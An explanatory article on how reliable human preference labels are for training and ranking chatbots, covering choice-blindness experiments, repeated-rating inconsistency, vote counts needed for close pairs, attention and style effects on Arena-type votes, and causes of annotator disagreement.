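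The same person can give the same response very different ratings, even when there is almost nothing to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw the same polite reply to a user's "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

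Ghafouri and colleagues call the ratings of the greeting a "non-attitude", a term from survey research for an answer given by someone who has no real opinion. They think the second annotator may instead have had an opinion that depended on what came to mind, since a neutral answer can look balanced or evasive. Of 44 cases in which someone rated identical text at least 15 points apart, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

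The researchers selected those 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate large changes but don't show how common they are. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs. Ratings are also a harder test of consistency than choices, because someone who uses a 100-point scale loosely might still pick the same response every time when comparing two. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between responses of clearly different quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

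### An experiment with swapped choices

Researchers can also test how well people know their own choices by misreporting a choice and seeing whether they object. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) tested the same idea with chatbot responses.

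Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, with responses of no more than 500 characters. On each trial, the participant read a conversation and two responses side by side, then clicked on the one they thought was better. On ten of the trials, a new page appeared 0.8 seconds later with a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a prompt for a written reason. Six of these pages showed the response the participant had chosen, and the other four showed the one they had rejected. The page did not label the response as A or B, and participants couldn't look back at the pair.

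This produced 200 swaps. In 18 of them (9%), the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen. Language models sorted the written reasons by which response they seemed to describe, and Wu reports that every classification was also checked by hand.

| What the written reason described | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
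| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The rejected response on the page | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42 cases, the prompt was about why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The justification page instead showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that response for its "specific and accurate information".

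The 9% figure probably understates how many people sensed that something was wrong. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine never objected during the task but described the swap in a later questionnaire. In 69 trials, participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice, so they remembered something about it even though they didn't object to the wrong response. In 42 trials, they praised something found only in the response they had rejected, which is the clearest evidence of people making up reasons afterwards.

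The experiment shows that people often have a weak memory of which response they chose, and that their written explanation may not describe what led to the choice. It doesn't show that the choice was random, because someone can choose the more accurate of two short texts for a good reason and remember little of the wording a second later. Testing whether the first choice was stable would require showing participants the same pair again and asking for a fresh choice, which Wu leaves to future work. The swaps also happened after the click, so an ordinary labeling task would already have recorded the right label.

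Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. This less prominent result is more direct evidence about the labels, since it compares two real choices on the same pair of responses. But different people made those choices, so the comparison can't separate changeable preferences from differences in taste.

Wu draws a much broader conclusion, that people construct their preferences while answering, influenced by the question's framing and context. If so, the errors in preference data follow patterns, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't average them out. Wu also argues that choice blindness can change preferences as well as hide them, citing earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face favored that face in later choices. Both claims have support in psychology, but the experiment with chatbot responses tested neither,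 because it didn't vary the question's framing or ask for later choices. Wu acknowledges that professional labeling tools often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to notice.

### How stable are moral choices?

Researchers have studied repeated choices more thoroughly outside chatbots. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies described patients by five features, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers switched the patients' sides and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognize.

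Three of the repeated pairs were easy. More than 99% of all choices went to the same patient, and the 52 participants in the analysis made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided people. The more popular patient got between 53% and 72% of choices, and participants made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their choice on any of the six pairs.

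These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 68% in the memory study. The kidney study measured how often each person made their more frequent choice, which can't be less than 50% of the time, while the memory study compared people's choices on two occasions. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will make the same choice on two random occasions about 76% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. The kidney choices still seem somewhat more stable, perhaps because participants could settle on a rule such as "the longest wait goes first" and apply it to a short list of facts.

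To compare people with themselves and with others, Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate predictive model on each session and applied the models to every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Some of the disagreement comes from the models, since even those trained on a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%. That makes 88.6% the practical maximum, and the 6.2-point difference between one person on two days and two different people is surprisingly small.

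Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their choices. On the three divisive pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they stuck to it (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). They were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal on the features each participant seemed to care about.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of options, and they did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to different features.

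A person who simplifies their choices over two weeks may be getting tired, or may have worked out what they really think. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone and would need to ask people for their reasons. But Wu's participants sometimes gave reasons for choices they had never made, so researchers would need to check those answers too.

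## Why are close comparisons hard to label?

When people are almost evenly divided between two responses, a single label is barely better than a coin toss at showing which response most of them prefer. If 55% of people prefer response A, an annotator picked at random will choose B 45% of the time. That choice may not be a mistake, since 45% of people do prefer B, but it gives the wrong answer to a developer who wants to know what most people prefer. Reversing the labels on many such pairs would only raise the share of wrong answers among them from 45% to 55%.

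### How many votes a close pair needs

Asking more people helps, but slowly. Suppose five people judge the pair independently and the developer goes with the majority. Response A gets exactly three votes 33.7% of the time, four votes 20.6% and all five 5.0%, so the majority favors A about 59% of the time, only four points more than a single label would. If 75% of people prefer A, a majority of five favors A about 90% of the time.

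For the majority to be right 95% of the time when 55% of people prefer A, the developer needs about 270 votes. The reason is that A's share of the votes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n* for *n* votes. With 100 votes this is five percentage points, as large as A's margin over an even split. Being right 95% of the time requires a margin of about 1.645 standard deviations. If *m* is the margin (0.05 in this case), then

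*n* ≈ (1.645 × 0.5 / *m*)² ≈ 0.68 / *m*².

The number of votes needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes. Halving a small score gap has the same effect, because a small gap *d* produces a margin of about *d*/4.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It requires enough votes to have a 90% chance of ruling out an even split, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. This takes nearly four times as many votes, or *n* ≈ 2.63/*m*².

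| People who prefer A | Majority of five is right | Votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time | Votes under Lee's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | about 6,800 | about 26,300 |
| 55% | 59% | about 270 | about 1,050 |
| 60% | 68% | about 65 | about 260 |
| 75% | 90% | 9 | about 40 |

Lee applies the rule to pairs of chatbots on Arena, where researchers can pool votes on many prompts. Of 34 pairs with at least 200 votes (not counting ties), six had margins of 10 points or less. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which would take about 500 votes to detect. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. When the top chatbots are close, very few votes can still decide which ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* presents a way to find the most influential votes, and reports that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes can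 be enough to change the leader.

These calculations assume independent votes, so they don't account for errors that annotators share, such as a habit of favoring long responses. According to Lee's formula, a correlation of just 0.0001 between votes raises the number of votes needed at 55% from 1,051 to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough. Lee found almost no correlation in the Arena votes, but Arena users rarely judge the same prompt. Votes might be more correlated when hundreds of annotators judge one pair under the same rubric.

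### What split votes reveal

Disagreement also helps show how much better one response is than another. If everyone always chose the better response, the labels would show only the order of the responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who choose response A. The gap is 0.20 when 55% choose A and 2.94 when 95% do.

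In this model, labels on close pairs are the most useful for measuring the score gap. The amount of information a label contributes, called its Fisher information, is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.25 when people are evenly split and about 0.05 when 95% agree. If 55 out of 100 people choose A, the 95% confidence interval for the score gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. A hundred labels can therefore be enough to show that the gap is small, but it may take many more to show which response is ahead.

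This works only if people's choices vary for the reason the model assumes. Suppose 95% of people prefer A, but one annotator in five clicks at random. A's share falls to 86%, and the estimated score gap falls from 2.9 to 1.8. The random clicks make the responses look closer in quality than they are.

### Votes on identical responses

Identical responses are the extreme case, because a voter has no reason in the text to prefer either one. The contest data that LMSYS released include some of these pairs, and Li's fourth-place team gave them only an 88% chance of a tie. The team set its fixed predictions after looking at the training labels and avoided extreme values because the labels are noisy, so the actual rate of ties may have been higher or lower.

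A small sample of the training data gives a rough idea of that rate. Among 100 very short conversations, 59 have identical responses, and voters called 55 of those pairs (93%) a tie. But 43 of the 59 came from requests to write a single dot, which a few users may have typed repeatedly, and all 43 were ties. Voters picked a winner in four of the other 16. One person typed "hi there", got "Hello!" from both chatbots and voted for A. Another typed "Hey there", got the same two replies and voted for B. In the remaining two cases, both chatbots returned only the word "ERROR".

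Sixteen pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that some voters pick a winner even when the texts are identical. These voters may have clicked carelessly or reacted to something outside the text, such as which response appeared first. Without a tie option, every annotator would have to pick a winner for these pairs, and the labels would look the same as labels based on a strong preference.

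### Differences that annotators miss

A near-even split can also hide a large difference in quality. Suppose responses A and B about a medicine are equally clear, but B recommends ten times the correct dose. If 10% of annotators check the dose and choose A, and the rest split evenly, A gets 55% of the votes. Two equally accurate responses that differ slightly in style could get the same result.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model that separates these cases:

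log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × true difference.

The log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which the Bradley-Terry model equates with the score gap. The true difference is how much better A would seem to an annotator who had considered everything relevant. Attention multiplies the effect of that difference on the choice, so when attention is zero, the difference has no effect. The default is a tendency to choose one response regardless of its merits, for example because of its position or a familiar format.

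The model takes its form from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people limit how much information they gather because gathering it takes effort. When a difference takes a lot of effort to check, the attention multiplier is low. Xing uses the theory to motivate the equation and doesn't claim that it proves the equation for every labeling task.

If one pair of responses has a true difference of 0.2 and attention of 1, and another has a true difference of 4 and attention of 0.05, both have log-odds of 0.2 when there is no default. In both cases 55% of people choose A, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a score gap of 0.2. Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Raising the second pair's attention to 1 would increase the share choosing A to 98%, while the first pair, whose attention is already 1, would stay at 55%.

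The number of labels needed to find the better response grows with the inverse square of the product of attention and the true difference. Halving attention therefore increases the number of labels needed as much as halving the difference does, and if attention is zero, no number of labels is enough. Attention also changes the earlier result about close pairs, because the Fisher information about the true difference is now *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of attention. At attention of 0.05, a label on an evenly split pair carries 1/400 of the information it would at full attention.

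Defaults can cause a worse problem by leading most people to choose the wrong response. Suppose attention and the true difference contribute 0.2 in favor of A, but B's neater layout contributes 0.5 in favor of B. The log-odds of choosing A are then −0.3, so only about 43% of people choose it. Collecting more votes would make the developer more confident that B is better.

Labels alone can't show which of these explanations is correct, because they only reveal the total log-odds. Xing shows that for any proposed true differences and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Telling the explanations apart requires other evidence, such as asking people to judge the same pair after checking the facts.

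Response times might help show how close a comparison is. Xing analyzes an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Researchers could infer a little about the size of the difference from the response time, but almost nothing from the choice. Everything relevant was visible in the bars, though. Response times may work less well for errors hidden in text, because someone who never notices a wrong dose has no reason to slow down.

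### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Differences in attention between pairs can also distort rankings. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The table shows one of the versions for which Xing confirms the result.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | People who choose the better response | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
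|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair, so counting the winner of each pair would give the correct order of A, B, C. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these percentages, because the gaps between its scores have to add up. A leads B by 0.4 in log-odds and B leads C by 2.0, so A should lead C by 2.4, but the observed lead is only 0.4.

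The model's scores can't match all three percentages exactly. If annotators judge all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores preserve each response's average share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%. The model therefore ranks B above A, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. More votes wouldn't change the result, because the example already uses the exact percentages.

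These levels of attention could arise if B and C had the same layout, making C's missing step easy to spot, while A took a different approach that was hard to compare with either. B would then score higher because it was easier than A to compare with C.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, leaving out ties. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was correct. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.008), but it is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. Attention may not be the cause, because pooling votes across prompts and voters can have the same effect.

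### Why similar chatbots can be easier to separate

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that when voters picked a winner between closely related chatbots, such as two versions of the same model, their votes split less evenly than the chatbots' scores predicted. We would expect the opposite if, as seems likely, related chatbots produce responses that are hard to tell apart.

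They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they recorded which pairs were versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, or other models from the same lab. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra multiplier *k* for each kind of pair:

log-odds of choosing A = *k* × (*a* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the chatbots' scores and *k* is 1 for unrelated chatbots. A larger *k* means more lopsided votes for the same score gap.

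Voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the higher-scored model more often than the scores predicted. The log-odds of it winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 times between sizes, and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and 70% to 76%. As an example of a comparison between sizes, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%.

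Choice theorists described this pattern decades ago. A 1960 example from the economist Gérard Debreu includes two recordings of the same piece of music among the options. Listeners can compare the recordings on the few details that differ, so they choose the better one more often than its general appeal would suggest. A choice between either recording and a different kind of music depends much more on taste.

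The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model expresses this mathematically. Suppose each person's liking for a response is its score plus random variation. If two responses share features that some people like and others dislike, their variations are correlated, and the shared part cancels when people compare them. A correlation of ρ multiplies the standard deviation of the difference by √(1 − ρ), so the same score gap produces a more lopsided vote. If unrelated chatbots have no correlation, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.47.

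The wording of the responses supports this explanation. In the 2025 Arena release, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.12 for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, compared with 1.07 for similarity in meaning. After accounting for wording, whether the chatbots were related added almost nothing. But family relationships still mattered in an earlier release. Their effect is hard to separate from that of wording because related chatbots tend to write alike.

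Bakshi and colleagues' result is evidence mainly against the idea that similar responses always get less attention. They present it as evidence against the attention model's prediction for pairs that are hard to tell apart, but Xing's equation allows readers to give more attention to similar responses, and a reader comparing two near-copies has fewer places to look for the difference. Hidden differences may therefore be more common between responses that are organized differently.

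The treatment of ties also affects the estimates. A voter who misses a small difference can call a tie, and the main analysis removes that vote. When Bakshi and colleagues included all ties in the model, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the multiplier for sizes barely changed, at 1.23. The estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs of chatbots. Results from the 2025 release point in the same direction, but the estimates for individual relationships are too uncertain to be conclusive.

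### Similar responses and equally good responses

Two responses can be similar without being equally good, and equally good without being similar.

| | Equally good | One clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar text** | Two correct answers that differ by a full stop | Two copies of a program, one with a bug |
| **Different text** | A good sonnet and a good limerick on one subject | A full answer and one about the wrong topic |

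Most people would probably call the two correct answers a tie. They might split evenly on the poems, with many holding a firm preference. People who ran the programs would clearly prefer one, while those who didn't would call a tie or guess. If annotators have to choose, all three pairs can end up with nearly even votes, but only the programs have an objectively better response that annotators could find by checking.

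Ties on Arena also depend on the prompt. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' overall ratings made little difference. When Tang and colleagues stopped updating chatbots' ratings after ties, predictions of later votes became slightly more accurate on average, even though those votes included ties.

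This shows that a tie is weak evidence that two chatbots are equally capable. The tied responses may still have been equally good, since a weak chatbot and a strong one can both name the capital of France correctly. A reward model scores responses, so it could reasonably learn from a tie even if that tie is weak evidence about the chatbots.

For the same reason, results about chatbots may not carry over to reward models. Developers often collect labels on two responses from the same chatbot, which tend to be more alike than responses from two versions. Bakshi and colleagues therefore tested human choices between summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24). The effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone, so they consider the question unresolved. If the effect holds for chatbot responses, the Bradley-Terry model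 would exaggerate the score gaps between similar responses relative to those between different ones.

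## What do people disagree about?

When annotators prefer opposite responses, they usually seem to disagree about style, what the prompt was asking for, or whether and how a chatbot should refuse. Zhang and colleagues concluded this from divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts contributed to more than three-quarters of the disagreements. Errors in a response contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These are rough estimates, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask annotators for their reasons.

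### Why annotators choose opposite responses

Annotators were divided on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they chose opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of one mark between the responses as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

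Annotators can be divided on many pairs even if they all want the same thing. Suppose everyone prefers response A in every pair, but each annotator picks B by mistake 10% of the time. Four annotators would still be divided on 34% of pairs. Evidence that people want different things has to come from the content of the pairs.

The researchers therefore read 100 random divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

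| Cause | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake exists or matters | 14% | 24% |
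| Refusal against refusal | How to word a refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the chatbot can do the task | 4% | 4% |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due more to its prompts than to its annotators. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness collection, whose writers were trying to provoke bad behavior, while HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

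One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response goes through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Someone buying a present might want the list, while someone who asked in passing might find it tiresome. Two annotators could therefore read both responses carefully, understand them fully and still choose differently.

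A HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server". PostgreSQL is a type of database software. One response is a first-person description of a robust and scalable server. The other shows the command line that a user of the software would see, ready for a command. A programmer who wanted to practice database commands would have no use for the first response, but an annotator who had never used PostgreSQL might not recognize the command line in the second. Asking more annotators would show which reading of the prompt is more common, but the person who wrote it presumably had one reading in mind, and that may not be the more common one.

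Annotators also disagree when only some of them notice an error. In another HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain mathematical group. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who knows this would reject the response, but one who doesn't might find the explanation convincing.

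Three of the researchers then coded 50 new divided pairs from each dataset to test the list. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6 on both datasets when all the causes had to match. The samples are also small, and with 100 pairs, a figure such as 38% has a margin of error of about ten points.

The method probably understates how much of the disagreement is due to chance. A coder can't detect a careless click from the text, but two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so the coder can usually attribute the split to taste. The researchers had also dropped the pairs with only slight preferences, where chance is likely to matter most. And because no annotator judged a pair twice, we can't tell from the labels which choices annotators would have made again. Asking annotators for their reasons would only partly help, since people in Wu's experiment sometimes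 explained choices they had never made.

People who share the same principles can also disagree if they rank them differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three annotators could each choose a different response if one puts accuracy first, another wants the chatbot to refer people to experts, and the third wants to avoid alarming the user.

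To see how often principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from two safety datasets on 21 principles. At least two principles favored opposite responses in 15% to 20% of pairs. When every principle that favored a response favored the same one, human annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF's harmlessness collection and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong, because the annotators weren't working from those 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some responses.

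### How length, formatting and tone affect choices

Annotators often disagree about length, but on average they favor longer responses. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response won 67% of its comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Users also tended to prefer responses that had more formatting and responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but notes that an unmeasured factor could explain the link.

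Longer responses may win more often because they come from better chatbots or contain more useful information, so the win rates don't show that padding a response would win votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, addressed the first possibility by reanalyzing PRISM, the dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale. They compared 29,347 responses with others to the same prompt, adjusting for which chatbot wrote each one. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Later in each conversation, people rated two responses from the same chatbot, and the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation.

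*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) separated the effect of length from the effects of other features, using about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. The researchers added the differences between the two responses' features to a Bradley-Terry model that also gave each chatbot a score. The table shows how the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) changed when a response had one standard deviation more of a feature.

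| Feature | Change in odds of winning | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Each effect is small, but a response often has several of these features at once, which also makes it hard to separate their effects. Zilinskas and colleagues' estimate for bold text was 20.4% before they added length and language to the model, nearly twice their estimate afterward.

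The effects of length and bold text also depend on the kind of response. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This fits the idea that people want a complete answer and gain less from extra text once they have it. Bold text was associated with more wins in requests for advice or explanations but had no clear effect in translations, where there is usually little to emphasize. The task results are only suggestive, because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and didn't check the sorting for accuracy.

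A confident tone can make people miss mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found that the crowdworkers had marked too few factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt. The crowdworkers marked these errors at rates 17 to 22 percentage points below the researchers' for confident responses, and 5 to 8 points below for cautious ones.

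The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious responses than in those written without a special tone, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious ones had more. Other crowdworkers rated overall quality and tended to give higher scores to responses that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't show which caused the other. They tested chatbots from 2023, such as Llama 2, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current ones.

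### When is a liking for style a bias?

A preference for a style is a bias when it distorts a person's judgment of something else they care about. The crowdworkers in the tone experiment were trying to find factual errors, and a confident tone made them miss some, which is hard to defend as a matter of taste. Preferring bold text because it makes the answer easier to find is not a bias in this sense.

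Formatting can make a text more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies used teaching materials, but people may read chatbot responses differently when choosing between them.

People's preference for longer answers also seems partly genuine. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback and found that at least 24% had asked for a longer or more detailed answer, while at least 7% had asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in their later ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. We wouldn't expect this pattern if length influenced everyone's judgment in the same way without their noticing.

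People rated longer responses as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer response has room for more facts, or they may have mistaken length for substance. Both could be true of the same person, even within one comparison.

Votes alone can't separate these explanations, because chatbots that people prefer also tend to use more formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by removing the estimated effect of formatting from the Compar:IA ranking. If formatting had mainly misled voters, the adjusted ranking should have matched tests of ability better. It correlated slightly less with all seven tests, but the differences were too uncertain to favor either ranking.

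Adjusting for style can change a ranking a great deal. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without the adjustment, along with experiments that change the formatting and keep the content fixed. Such experiments would show whether formatting affects votes, but deciding whether it should would still require knowing what the voters wanted from the response.

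### Do annotators always have a preference?

The explanations so far assume that annotators prefer one response, even if mistakenly. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine people's labels. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. Later research found that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. For example, they choose differently after reading "90% survival rate" than after reading "10% mortality rate".

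Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds. They applied these categories to the 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave very different ratings to identical text.

| Kind of response | Meaning | Example, with the two ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real opinion but has to answer | A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game (89 and 15) | 25 (57%) |
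| Constructed preference | The person forms a view while answering, and it depends on what they notice | A chatbot agrees to change the subject from slavery (90 and 59) | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A chatbot repeats the user's sentence word for word (91 and 50) | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be settled | A chatbot agrees with a political statement about insurrection (63 and 85) | 1 (2%) |

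The percentages cover only these inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified every inconsistent rating of generic content, such as greetings, as a non-attitude. But they defined non-attitudes partly by whether the content gave people a plausible reason to prefer one response, so this result partly follows from the definition.

PRISM's design may also explain some of the changes. Participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt together, so someone might score the same greeting 50 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a broken one. That person could have a stable preference and be using the scale to compare the responses on the screen.

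The researchers also tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

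Some of the "equivalent" prompts are less alike, however. Both prompts in one pair ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but one describes a security researcher who won't exploit what they find, and the other comes from someone studying security testing. A person could reasonably see different risks in the two. Both datasets also consist of ratings, which are a harder test of consistency than choices.

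Carelessness is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues say that PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining participants rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. This makes general carelessness less likely, although an attentive person can still lose focus on a few items.

The inconsistencies in PluriHarms didn't look random, which matters because random ones would mostly cancel out in a large enough sample. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing them would produce a better reward model, and they accept that RLHF works well in practice. Their evidence supports the claim that some labels express no settled preference,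 but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

### Can better instructions remove the disagreement?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), of the technology company Cisco, argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that researchers can prevent much of the unwanted disagreement. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks and small trials to find problems before the main study. They also argue that the amount of disagreement to remove depends on the task. If people are counting how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. Labeling an image leaves some room for doubt, and deciding whether a sentence is sexist depends on people's own beliefs and experience. They say researchers should keep and study the disagreement in that last case.

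Choosing between chatbot responses combines all three kinds of task. An annotator may have to check a date, decide whether a response followed an instruction and react to its tone. Better instructions for annotators should help most with checking the date and least with reacting to the tone.

Instructions can also create agreement by telling people what to prefer. For HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, NVIDIA told annotators to choose the shorter response when two were otherwise equal. An annotator who likes long answers and one who likes short answers would then give the same label without either changing their mind. Such instructions help a developer who has already decided how the chatbot should write, but they hide what users would have chosen.

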